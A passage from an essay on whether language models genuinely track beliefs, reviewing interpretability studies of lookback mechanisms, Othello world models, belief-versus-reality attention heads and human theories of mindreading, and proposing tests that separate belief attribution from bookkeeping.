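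If a cloakroom attendant changed the number on both halves of your ticket, you would still get your coat. Similarly, swapping the labels at the characters' and containers' names should not change the model's answer, because the address and the pointer both come from those labels. Swapping them while holding the activations at the drinks fixed should change the answer, because then only the pointer changes. Both predictions were right, and the second swap changed the answer in layers 20 to 34. If the model simply associated Carla with coffee, there would be no reason to expect this difference.

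### When Bob can see what Carla does

When the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model has to combine what he did with what he saw her do. Prakash and colleagues propose that it does this with a third lookback, the visibility lookback. The model forms a label for the relation between Bob and Carla, keeps one copy at the sentence about who can observe whom, and sends another to the question. The model then matches the two copies to retrieve information about Carla.

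To test this, the researchers swapped activations between stories where one character could observe the other and stories where that character could not, then checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink. Swapping the activations at the sentence about observation worked in layers 10 to 23, and swapping those at the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when they made both swaps together.

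The proposed explanation is that the model has already split the ticket by those middle layers, so after one half is replaced, the two no longer match. This is plausible, but information that moved gradually from the sentence to the question might also leave such a gap, so this evidence is less specific than the answer "beer".

It is also unclear what the visibility lookback brings forward, so the step most relevant to minds is the one Prakash and colleagues understand least. They think it brings forward Carla's order label, which would let the model look up her drink when the question is about Bob. As evidence, they report that intervention accuracy fell when they blocked attention from a sentence about observation to earlier sentences. This shows that the model needs something from those sentences, but not that it needs Carla's label.

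### Other models and other stories

The tests used only stories that the model answered correctly. This excluded few stories, since Llama-3-70B-Instruct was right 95% of the time without sentences about observation and 92% with them. But the results describe how the model reaches right answers, and it may reach wrong ones differently. The stories also follow only four templates, although they draw on 103 names, 21 objects and 23 contents or other states.

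Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same mechanism. Many smaller models did the task too poorly to study. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72% without sentences about observation and only 31% with them.

In stories with three characters, the three larger models succeeded when nobody could observe anyone else, but even they could not answer reliably when the story included who could observe whom. They evidently found it easier to keep track of more names and drinks than to work out what each person had seen.

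Prakash and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in BigToM, the test that includes the barista's milk. They replaced the activations at the last token with those from an unrelated story whose answer was "thrilling plot". Doing this in layers 33 to 51 changed the model's answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk", while doing it after layer 59 changed the answer to "thrilling plot". This extension matters because people in BigToM can be wrong about the facts, while Bob and Carla at worst don't know them. The researchers call it preliminary because BigToM's stories don't allow all the swaps they made in the restaurant stories.

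The part of the activations that held the drink label in the restaurant stories was different from the part that held the corresponding label in BigToM. The model may store the label differently in different kinds of story, or the search for the relevant part may have picked up something peculiar to each set of stories. Either way, the similarity is in the steps and the layers, not in a single representation reused across stories.

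### Is it only bookkeeping?

A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that it has much to do with beliefs. Carla's belief that the cup contains coffee is true, so the same two lookbacks would work if the question were what is in her cup. Prakash and colleagues took the idea of order labels from research on how models connect names with attributes, a task that need not involve beliefs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) likewise describes a pointer that a model uses to retrieve one item that a text has paired with another.

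On this view, only the visibility lookback concerns minds. Even there, the model doesn't have to supply the principle that people believe what they see, because the prompt says that characters form beliefs only by acting themselves or observing the action. The prompt also requires the answer "unknown" when a character has no belief. The pseudocode for stories without observation has no line that returns "unknown", the answer that depends on noticing what Bob doesn't know.

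The characters do make some difference, though. If the question is what Bob believes about Carla's cup, the answer is "unknown". When the researchers changed only the character label, the model named the drink instead. A rule that mapped the cup directly to its contents would have given the same answer before and after the change.

Another reply is that attributing beliefs may consist largely of such bookkeeping. Any mindreader needs to keep track of which content belongs to which person, even if the same machinery has other uses. Whether a record is of Bob's beliefs depends on how it changes. It should change when Bob sees or hears about something, and stay the same when something happens without his knowledge.

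Steele and colleagues found some evidence of such rules in their stories about coloured cups. Some stories say that Anna believes the cup is blue, while others say only that she saw Ben paint it blue. In base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the part of the activations that controlled answers in one case had 74–97% of its usual effect in the other. So the models stored a belief in a similar way whether the text stated it or they had to infer it.

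GPT-4o-mini also usually updated a stated belief correctly. If the character then saw someone paint the object another colour, the model gave the new colour in 91% of cases. If the character didn't see this happen, the model kept the old colour in 84%. This requires more than connecting names with colours, although the experiment tested only the model's answers, not its activations.

The reply seems right in principle, but the evidence from Llama supports only part of it. The restaurant stories test one simple rule about access, which the prompt supplies, and the model only has to name what is in a container. They don't test whether the model would use Bob's belief to predict what he does, which is part of the encyclopedia's third requirement for mindreading.

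### Can researchers find any algorithm in any network?

Even the claim that Llama uses lookbacks depends on how freely researchers may match the steps of an algorithm to activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible mapping is allowed, almost any network implements almost any algorithm for a task. They make five assumptions:

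- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

Roughly, this is because each input has its own activations, so a complicated enough mapping can identify the two stories in a swap. It can then compute what the algorithm would answer and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The mapping thus solves the task for the network, much as the programmers did the thinking for Block's machine.

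Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. In one task, a text introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the model has to complete it with "Juana". A flexible mapping reached an intervention accuracy of 100% on language models with random parameters, which can't do the task at all. A simpler, linear mapping came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

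One answer is to test the mapping on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. They conclude that generalisation should play a crucial part in such research.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop this answer in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Geiger also worked on the lookback study. They accept the proof and compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that loose definitions make it trivial for a physical system to implement a computation. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even if the mapping is very contrived, but they think saying so explains little unless it helps predict what the network will do in new situations.

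Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If she does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also be able to do it with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, the explanation was wrong or too general. By this standard, the lookback account does fairly well. It predicted the answer "beer", and the same steps appeared in other models. The different locations in BigToM count somewhat against it.

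The proof is also less of a problem for the lookback study than it may seem. In their main tests, Prakash and colleagues copied all the activations at a given word and layer, so the results could not have come from a flexible mapping instead of the model. They repeated the tests with small parts of the activations, using a linear method fitted on 80 examples and checked on another 80.

Linear methods can also mislead, however. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a linear mapping to make it look as if Pythia-1B, a small language model, chose "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman". The model follows no such rule. The mapping had joined a direction in the activations that distinguishes men from women to an unrelated direction that changes the verb. A similar mapping seemed to find the step in which Llama-3.1-8B carries the one in two-digit addition. But removing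 that part of the activations lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly relied on it. The researchers conclude that high intervention accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

Copying all the activations at a word avoids this problem because it doesn't combine directions that the model keeps separate, though such a swap is coarse. The answer "beer" shows that something at the colon selects drink 1, but not that a single label does so. Removing the supposed label from an unaltered story, as Steele and colleagues did with their router, would show whether the model needs it.

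### An intervention that would separate belief from bookkeeping

To separate the two, researchers need a story in which Bob's belief is false and affects what he does. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer and goes outside. Carla then replaces the beer with water. In one version Bob watches her through the window, and in the other he doesn't. A customer then orders a beer, and Bob wants to serve it.

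The researchers would first ask the model about Bob's belief and find a small part of its activations, at the words of the story, that determines whether it answers "beer" or "water". They would then copy only this part from the version of the story in which Bob watches into the version in which he doesn't. Copying all the activations at the sentence about what he sees would be little different from rewriting that sentence. Because the model processes the story before the question, they could make the same swap whichever question follows.

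| Question | If the model attributes a belief | If it only keeps a record of contents |
|---|---|---|
| What does Bob think is in the bottle? | changes to "water" | changes to "water" |
| Will Bob pour the customer a drink from it? | changes to "no" | stays "yes" |
| What is in the bottle? | stays "water" | stays "water" |
| What does Carla think is in it? | stays "water" | stays "water" |

The important question is the one about pouring, and the last two check that the swap changes only what Bob believes. By comparison, steering Mistral's belief signals barely changed its predictions of actions.

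A variant could replace Bob with a stock list that still has "beer" written next to the bottle. If the same part of the activations also controlled the model's answers about the list, the mechanism would not be specific to beliefs. That alone would not be evidence against the model representing Bob's belief, as long as swapping those activations also changed its predictions of what Bob will do.

The test needs a model that predicts Bob's actions correctly in both unaltered versions. An unchanged prediction from any other model would provide no new information.

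## Models and people that mix belief reasoning with shortcuts

The test with Bob's bottle checks whether or not a single record guides the model's predictions. But a model might use such a record for only some stories, or the record might be only roughly right. People who call mindreading "a matter of degree" often don't distinguish these two possibilities.

A language model could have a limited ability to reason about beliefs, mix belief reasoning with shortcuts, or both. Two tourists in Paris illustrate the difference. Anna speaks enough French to order lunch but not to follow a joke, so her ability is limited. Ben speaks French fluently but usually takes the shortcut of pointing at the menu.

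### A "motley mix" of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that models combine real understanding with much cheaper tricks. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and divide it into three tiers:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of one thing. For example, one pattern of activations in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures.
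- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects things into facts, and can keep those facts up to date as a situation changes.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them all, as when a network stops memorising sums and learns a general method of addition.

In Sally's case, the middle tier would be a record that she thinks the marble is in the basket, which changes if she looks through the keyhole. The top tier would be a general way of working out what anyone believes from what they have seen and heard. A mindreader needs at least some of the top tier, because otherwise the record would be right only in familiar stories.

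A model that reaches a higher tier keeps the mechanisms from the tiers below. Training does little to limit how many mechanisms a model develops, and they work in parallel on the same answer. Beckmann and Queloz call the result a "motley mix". When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, for instance, one mechanism estimates that the sum is near 92 and another computes that it ends in 5. Together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

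This example also shows that a mixture needn't be shallow. If one mechanism's estimate is always less than 5 away from the right answer and another gets the last digit right, together they give every sum correctly, though neither can add alone. In the same way, one mechanism could register who was in the room and another where the marble went, and together they could track beliefs. A collection with one rule for opaque bags and another for transparent ones is shallow, because it will fail on a new kind of bag.

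Mechanisms can also interfere with each other. Researchers have found a part of some models that correctly processes the logical form of an argument, but other parts that respond to its content outweigh it. The models are therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as "all apples are vegetations". Something similar might explain why GPT-4 did so badly on the story in which Anna finds ice cream in a transparent container labelled "jam". The model may have had a correct signal about what she could see, but one too weak to outweigh the label.

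Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use shortcuts too. They think people differ from models in being able to override a shortcut and look for a few principles that explain many things. That seems right about what people can do, but people's answers to the Moses question suggest that they often don't. Reasoning models have some chance to correct themselves as they write out their steps, but more reasoning made o3-mini worse at recognising true beliefs.

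It may be possible to separate a model's belief reasoning from its shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz describe work by Merullo and colleagues, who sorted a model's parameters by whether small changes to them caused errors on many inputs or only a few. Removing the parameters that mattered for only a few inputs suppressed recitation and answers from memory but largely spared logical reasoning. Researchers could remove the same kind of parameters and then test the model on false-belief stories. A model that had memorized Sally's story should then fail, while one that worked out her belief should still pass.

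### The Othello network and its two kinds of shortcut

The network that learned Othello from lists of moves is useful for studying such mixtures, because the rules of the game determine exactly what a correct record of the board would contain. Players capture an opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own, so a single move can change the owner of many squares. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds a square.

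The network still learned to play legally. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), training on randomly generated games reduced how often its preferred move was illegal from 93% to 0.01%. Researchers could read the state of every square from its activations, and linear probes did this almost perfectly when each disc was labeled by whether it belonged to the player about to move, rather than by its color. When researchers changed the activations representing a disc, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

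But the network also uses shortcuts. Some of its neurons track how far the game has gone and favour edge squares late on, when moves there are more common. In the last few moves, the network seems to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules work well enough when few squares are left. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post, suggests that even this record may come from many rules, each for a small area of the board, though it could not rule out that the network also uses a compact general method.

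These shortcuts differ in whether they help build a record or bypass it. If a patchwork of rules produces an accurate record of the board and the network chooses its moves from that record, it still has a model of the board. The late-game rules let it choose a move without using the record. With Sally, a rule such as "people notice what happens in front of them" could help build a record of her belief, and people surely use such rules too. A rule that produces the answer "basket" because stories like this usually end that way bypasses the record. Finding heuristics inside a model therefore doesn't show that it isn't mindreading, since it may be using them to work out what someone believes.

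A network can also contain a record that it doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer version of the Othello network that chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Its activations contained a record of the board, but its choices didn't depend on that record. A four-layer version did use its record of the board to choose moves.

### What James thinks and what is true

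Othello has 64 squares and nothing hidden, so it can only suggest what to look for in stories about beliefs. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a more direct example in *Mechanist*, which describes a system of AI agents, also called Mechanist, that proposes and runs experiments on other models. In one set of its experiments, a model reads that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The model then has to complete a sentence about either where the final is or where James thinks it is.

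The system searched Pythia-1B, a small open model, for attention heads that mattered for one question but not the other, and switched them off by setting their output to zero.

| Heads switched off | Correct about reality | Correct about James's belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 86% |
| One head in layer 4 | 71% | 34% |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 21% | 100% |

Switching off random heads changed little, and the model still predicted ordinary text about as well. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has separate heads for what others believe and for what it takes to be true, and that its mistakes come from interference between them.

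The interference seems to be mostly one-way. With the three later heads off, the model usually answered "Los Angeles" even when the question was about reality, so those heads normally suppress James's belief. They sometimes suppress it when the question is about James, since the model's answers about him improved without them. But switching off the head in layer 4 made answers about reality slightly worse, whereas they should have improved if the two groups simply worked against each other.

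The head in layer 4 probably doesn't have much to do with minds either. The text has just stated what James believes, and the question nearly repeats that sentence, so copying "Los Angeles" is enough to answer it. Language models develop heads that complete repeated sequences, whatever those sequences are about. This explanation would fit the timing, since the model did well on questions about James's belief after only 2,000 steps of training, while its ability to resist his mistake developed gradually over the remaining 141,000. A better test would include only what James had read in a newspaper and leave the model to infer his belief.

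Wang and colleagues then used the heads to improve the models. A probe predicted from the activations which question the model was answering, and the system amplified the matching heads.

| Model | Gain from a hint in the prompt | Gain from amplifying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Pythia-1B | 3.1 points | 8.8 points |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.1 points | 3.5 points |

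Very few right answers became wrong. But the biggest improvement was in Pythia-410M, the one Pythia model in which the system found no clearly separate heads, so the improvement is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. The probe also did part of the task for the model, whereas a person asked about James has to notice without help that the question is about his view and not the facts.

Larger models can have the opposite problem. In a multiple-choice version, GPT-5.4 was always right about reality but gave the character's belief only 49% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 55% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69%. The questions were deliberately difficult and concerned familiar facts, so a model had to set aside something it knew well, which a story about a marble in a basket doesn't require. When people make this kind of error, psychologists call it egocentric interference. In the reverse,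 called altercentric interference, someone else's belief distorts one's own judgment of the facts.

### Abilities that are only partly there

Each part of such a mixture could be simply present or absent, or the parts could themselves come in degrees. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), who had all worked on the original Othello network, give a precise sense in which a part could come in degrees.

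Let *z* be a network's activations, *m*(*z*) a simplified description of the world that a simple function can read from them, and *y*(*z*) the network's output. The description is causally complete if it is enough to determine the output, so that for some function *r*

*y*(*z*) = *r*(*m*(*z*)).

This is a lot to ask of anything as complicated as a chatbot. More often, the description determines only one aspect *a* of the output:

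*a*(*y*(*z*)) = *r*(*m*(*z*)).

Their example is a network that writes product reviews one character at a time. Researchers found a single neuron that determined whether a review was positive or negative, but not what the next character would be. Li and colleagues add that a description may work only for some kinds of input, and that these equations usually hold only approximately. In that case, the world model explains part of the network's behaviour, and heuristics may explain the rest. They give the Othello network as an example.

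A model's record of Sally's belief could fall short in several ways. It might determine the model's prediction of where she will look but not its prediction of whether she will be surprised. It might work in stories about moved objects but not in stories about lies, or be right only most of the time. These shortcomings can occur separately, so there is no single scale from "no theory of mind" to "full theory of mind".

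Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tracked how a partial ability develops. They tested versions of Olmo2 and Pythia models saved at different points in training on 192 short stories. In one, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he watches or while he is out. The last sentence says where David "thinks" the wine is or where he "goes to get" it, and the model fills in the place.

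Scores on such stories depend both on whether the model takes account of what David saw and on whether it favors one place. Adding the scores from the false-belief and true-belief versions separates the two. A model that ignores what David saw will answer "garage" equally often in both versions of the story. If it does so with probability *p*, it scores *p* when his belief is false and 1 − *p* when it is true, so the two scores add up to 100%. A sum above 100% therefore indicates sensitivity to what he saw. The table applies this to Rivière and colleagues' scores, averaged over the saved versions.

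| Model and wording | False belief | True belief | Sum above 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo2 13B, "thinks" | 67.5% | 50.3% | 17.8 points |
| Olmo2 13B, "goes to get" | 29.5% | 78.1% | 7.6 points |
| Pythia 12B, "thinks" | 39.9% | 60.2% | 0.1 points |
| Pythia 12B, "goes to get" | 28.8% | 68.1% | −3.1 points |

Pythia 12B, which was trained on less than a tenth as much text as Olmo2 13B, was not sensitive to what David saw. Olmo2 13B was somewhat sensitive, but the word "thinks" affected its answers more, making it much more likely to say "garage" whether or not David had watched the move. These averages include early versions of the model that had learned little, so they understate its performance by the end of training. Its accuracy on false beliefs without the word "thinks" eventually rose slightly above 50%.

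Some of this development followed the order one would expect if tracking beliefs depends on tracking facts. The model correctly answered where the wine started and ended up before it did well on questions about David's beliefs. But when asked where Marta thinks the wine is, it favoured the garage, although she had moved the wine out of there herself. This mistake was more likely when David's belief was false. The model also did poorly when asked who had originally put the wine in the garage, and tended to name Marta.

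Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have "overlapping sensitivities" rather than a single ability. The mistake about Marta supports this, because the model seems to have detected that somebody's information was out of date without reliably connecting this to David. Attributing a belief means attributing it to someone in particular, so this sensitivity is a step towards mindreading but still some way short of it.

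### Two systems for tracking beliefs in people

People may also be mixed systems. In 2009, Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed that adults track beliefs with two systems. One is fast and takes little effort but works in only a limited range of cases, while the other is flexible but slow and effortful. Psychologists still disagree about whether the evidence supports this.

Apperly and Butterfill later described how the fast system could work without representing beliefs as such. In this "minimal theory of mind", a person registers an object at the place where they last encountered it, and acts as if it is still there. Sally registers the marble in the basket, so if she wants it, she will go to the basket. This resembles the rule "name the place where the character last saw the object", but it also connects what people have encountered with their goals and actions.

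The fast system should make a characteristic mistake, which Apperly and Butterfill call a signature limit. A registration connects a person with an object but leaves out how the person thinks of it. Suppose Sally's marble is red on one side and blue on the other. She sees the red side as the marble goes into the basket. Later, she sees the blue side as Anne takes it out and puts it in the box, and she concludes there are two marbles. If she wants the red one, she will look in the basket. But a system that only tracks registrations predicts she will look in the box, because that is where she last saw the marble.

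Researchers could give this story to a language model. If the model handled absent characters and secret witnesses but consistently chose the box, it would probably be tracking something like registrations. Researchers would learn much more from that pattern than from a score of 80%. The lookbacks in Llama-3-70B connect characters with containers and their contents, so they might have a similar limit.

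A minimal theory of mind seems to count partly as genuine mindreading, because it keeps a separate record for each person, updates it with what that person encounters, and uses it to predict what they will do. The label rule does none of this. But the minimal theory can't represent a belief about which object is which, so it would be misleading to say that it attributes beliefs in the full sense.

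People also predict one another without tracking beliefs. If you ask for the bill in a restaurant, you expect the waiter to bring it because that is what waiters do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of views called pluralism, on which people understand each other through social norms, stereotypes and character traits as well as mental states. Some pluralists still treat theory of mind as central, while others think that no method is primary. Pluralists also point out that we often explain people's behaviour to justify or influence it, not only to predict it.

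If pluralists are right, it is unreasonable to demand that a model answer every question about people from one unified theory. But pluralism doesn't make every good prediction mindreading. The prediction about the waiter isn't mindreading when a person makes it, so it isn't when a model does. The test is whether the person or model could think about the waiter's beliefs if he went to the wrong table.

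### When more than one answer is plausible

Both the model and the person in these examples have a right answer to aim for. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, doubt that everyday mindreading has one. Even Maxi, who left his chocolate in a blue cupboard, might look first in the green one if he knows that his mother prefers to keep food there. We ignore this possibility because of how people tell stories, but we can't rely on that in real life.

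They give two general reasons. First, we see only a little of what people do, and many beliefs would explain it. The story doesn't rule out, for example, that Maxi thinks his chocolate is in the blue cupboard every day except Thursdays. Second, people aren't perfectly rational, so we have to decide which of their choices reflect what they want and which are mistakes. They therefore think accuracy isn't enough, and that successful mindreading also means ascribing mental states that other people, including the person in question, would recognise as plausible and appropriate.

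On this account, a mindreader starts by ruling out mental states the other person couldn't have. Anna Karenina, for example, can't have had views on smartphones. A few plausible candidates then come to mind, shaped by years of dealing with other people, and the mindreader selects the one that best fits the context and the group's norms. Apperly and colleagues call this coordination because it aims at agreement, and asynchronous because a person can do it alone.

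Yeung showed groups of 20 adults a picture of a man talking with his daughter. With no further information, 60% thought he was focused on what she was saying, and 20% thought he was worried about news he was going to give her. With the added information that he had invited her out to tell her he was divorcing her mother, 80% chose the worry. In a larger study, 2,612 people interpreted nine stories whose writers had decided the right answers. People did better with writers who resembled them, but the best mindreaders depended least on this resemblance.

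If this account is right, heuristics are a normal part of human mindreading. The first answer a person thinks of may be a guess from experience, and part of the skill is choosing a different one when the context requires it. If a model initially favors "chocolate" because of the label on a transparent bag, that alone doesn't rule out genuine mindreading, as long as the model can then reject that answer.

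But agreement with other people is a much better standard for answers than for the process behind them. A language model could learn from an enormous amount of human writing which interpretations people find plausible, and produce them without tracking anyone's beliefs. Block's machine would do so perfectly. Apperly and colleagues are explaining why people who already have concepts such as belief differ in how well they use them, but agreement can't show that a model has those concepts.

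### How often must belief tracking decide the answer?

Suppose a model tracks beliefs and also uses a shortcut. We shouldn't decide whether to call it a mindreader by how often belief tracking determines its answers, even with a threshold that sounds reasonable, such as more than half the time.

In a hypothetical test of 100 stories, the shortcut gives the right answer in 90 ordinary stories and the wrong answer in the other ten, for example because the bag is transparent. For simplicity, we assume that belief tracking is always right. The table compares three models.

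| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories decided by belief tracking | 0 of 90 | 45 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Conflict stories decided by belief tracking | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Share of all stories decided by belief tracking | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Correct answers | 100 | 95 | 90 |

Model C relies on belief tracking nine times as often as Model A, but never when it is needed. Model A uses shortcuts in routine cases and switches to belief tracking in unusual ones, as a person might. Model A is clearly the better mindreader, so mindreading can't be judged by the share of all answers that come from belief tracking.

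In a real network, it may not even be clear which mechanism decided an ordinary answer, because their effects add up. Let *b* be the strength of the belief signal and *h* the strength of the shortcut. If there are two possible answers, the probability of choosing the right one might be

1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *h*)) in an ordinary story, and

1 / (1 + e^−(*b* − *h*)) in a conflict story.

| Belief signal | Shortcut | Correct in ordinary stories | Correct in conflict stories |
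|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 3 | 99.3% | 27% |
| 3 | 3 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 99.97% | 88% |

With a belief signal of 2, the model would usually get an ordinary story right even if researchers removed one of the two signals, so a correct answer can't be attributed to either signal alone. Results on ordinary stories are also nearly the same across the last three rows, so only the conflict stories show how strong the belief signal is.

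This suggests that, at a minimum, a model's answers should follow belief tracking more often than a shortcut when the two conflict, which here means that *b* is greater than *h*. This should hold for more than one shortcut, including treating every character as mistaken. How far a model should exceed this minimum is partly a matter of choice, and the obvious comparison is with how people do on the same stories.

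A model that falls below the minimum may still sometimes attribute a belief. If it answers a conflict story correctly, but answers incorrectly once researchers remove its record of Sally's belief, then it used that record in its original answer. There can be a definite answer to whether the model used her belief in that story even if there is no definite answer to whether it is a mindreader.

Researchers can already sort a network's answers this way. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a search for the largest set of inputs on which a proposed algorithm matches the network's behavior when researchers swap its activations. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) extends this to several algorithms and assigns each input to one of them if the match is close enough. For false-belief stories, one algorithm could track beliefs and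 another follow the label.

The result depends on how close a match researchers require. A belief-tracking algorithm might cover 70 of 100 stories if it has to predict 80% of the swaps correctly, but only 40 if it has to predict 95%. Researchers should report both numbers.

### Do degrees dissolve the question?

A critic could say that if every model mixes some belief tracking with some shortcuts, we can no longer meaningfully ask whether its mindreading is genuine. Calling it "genuine" may mean only that we are satisfied with the mixture.

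But some systems have no belief tracking at all. Block's machine has none, and neither does the label rule, however many stories they get right. For everything else, one can measure the ways in which models differ:

| How models differ | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Strength against shortcuts | Accuracy when a shortcut gives the wrong answer |
| Sensitivity to what someone knows | Accuracy on false and true beliefs together, beyond 100% |
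| Range of concepts | How many kinds of mental state the model can handle |
| Range of contexts | In how many different situations it can handle each one |
| Reach of the internal record | Which answers change when researchers change the record |

Apperly and colleagues propose the two measures of range for children. One child may understand desires, ignorance and false beliefs but apply the idea of a false belief only in the simplest stories, while another may have fewer concepts but use them in many situations. Apperly and colleagues predict that the range of contexts will tell us more about a child's later social abilities than the number of concepts. Nobody knows whether something similar is true of language models, but researchers could check which measure better predicts how a model does in long conversations with people.

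Li and colleagues would stop asking whether a network "understands" and ask instead whether it has a world model in their sense. They think the first question invites confusion, while the second leads to experiments. This seems premature for mindreading, because a record of who believes what could meet their definition and still leave out how beliefs combine with desires to produce actions. We therefore need some idea of what mindreading is to know which records to look for.

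The measurements also don't determine how they should be combined. One model might resist shortcuts well but understand only beliefs about where things are, while another understands promises, grudges and white lies but is easily misled by a label. There may be no fact about which of them is closer to genuine mindreading. But choosing between them for a particular purpose can be easy. An assistant that should warn Matt about the contaminated burgers has to recognise that he doesn't know they are contaminated, and warn him even though most athletes who order a burger need no warning. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the assistant could also follow Sally's mistake about the two-coloured marble.
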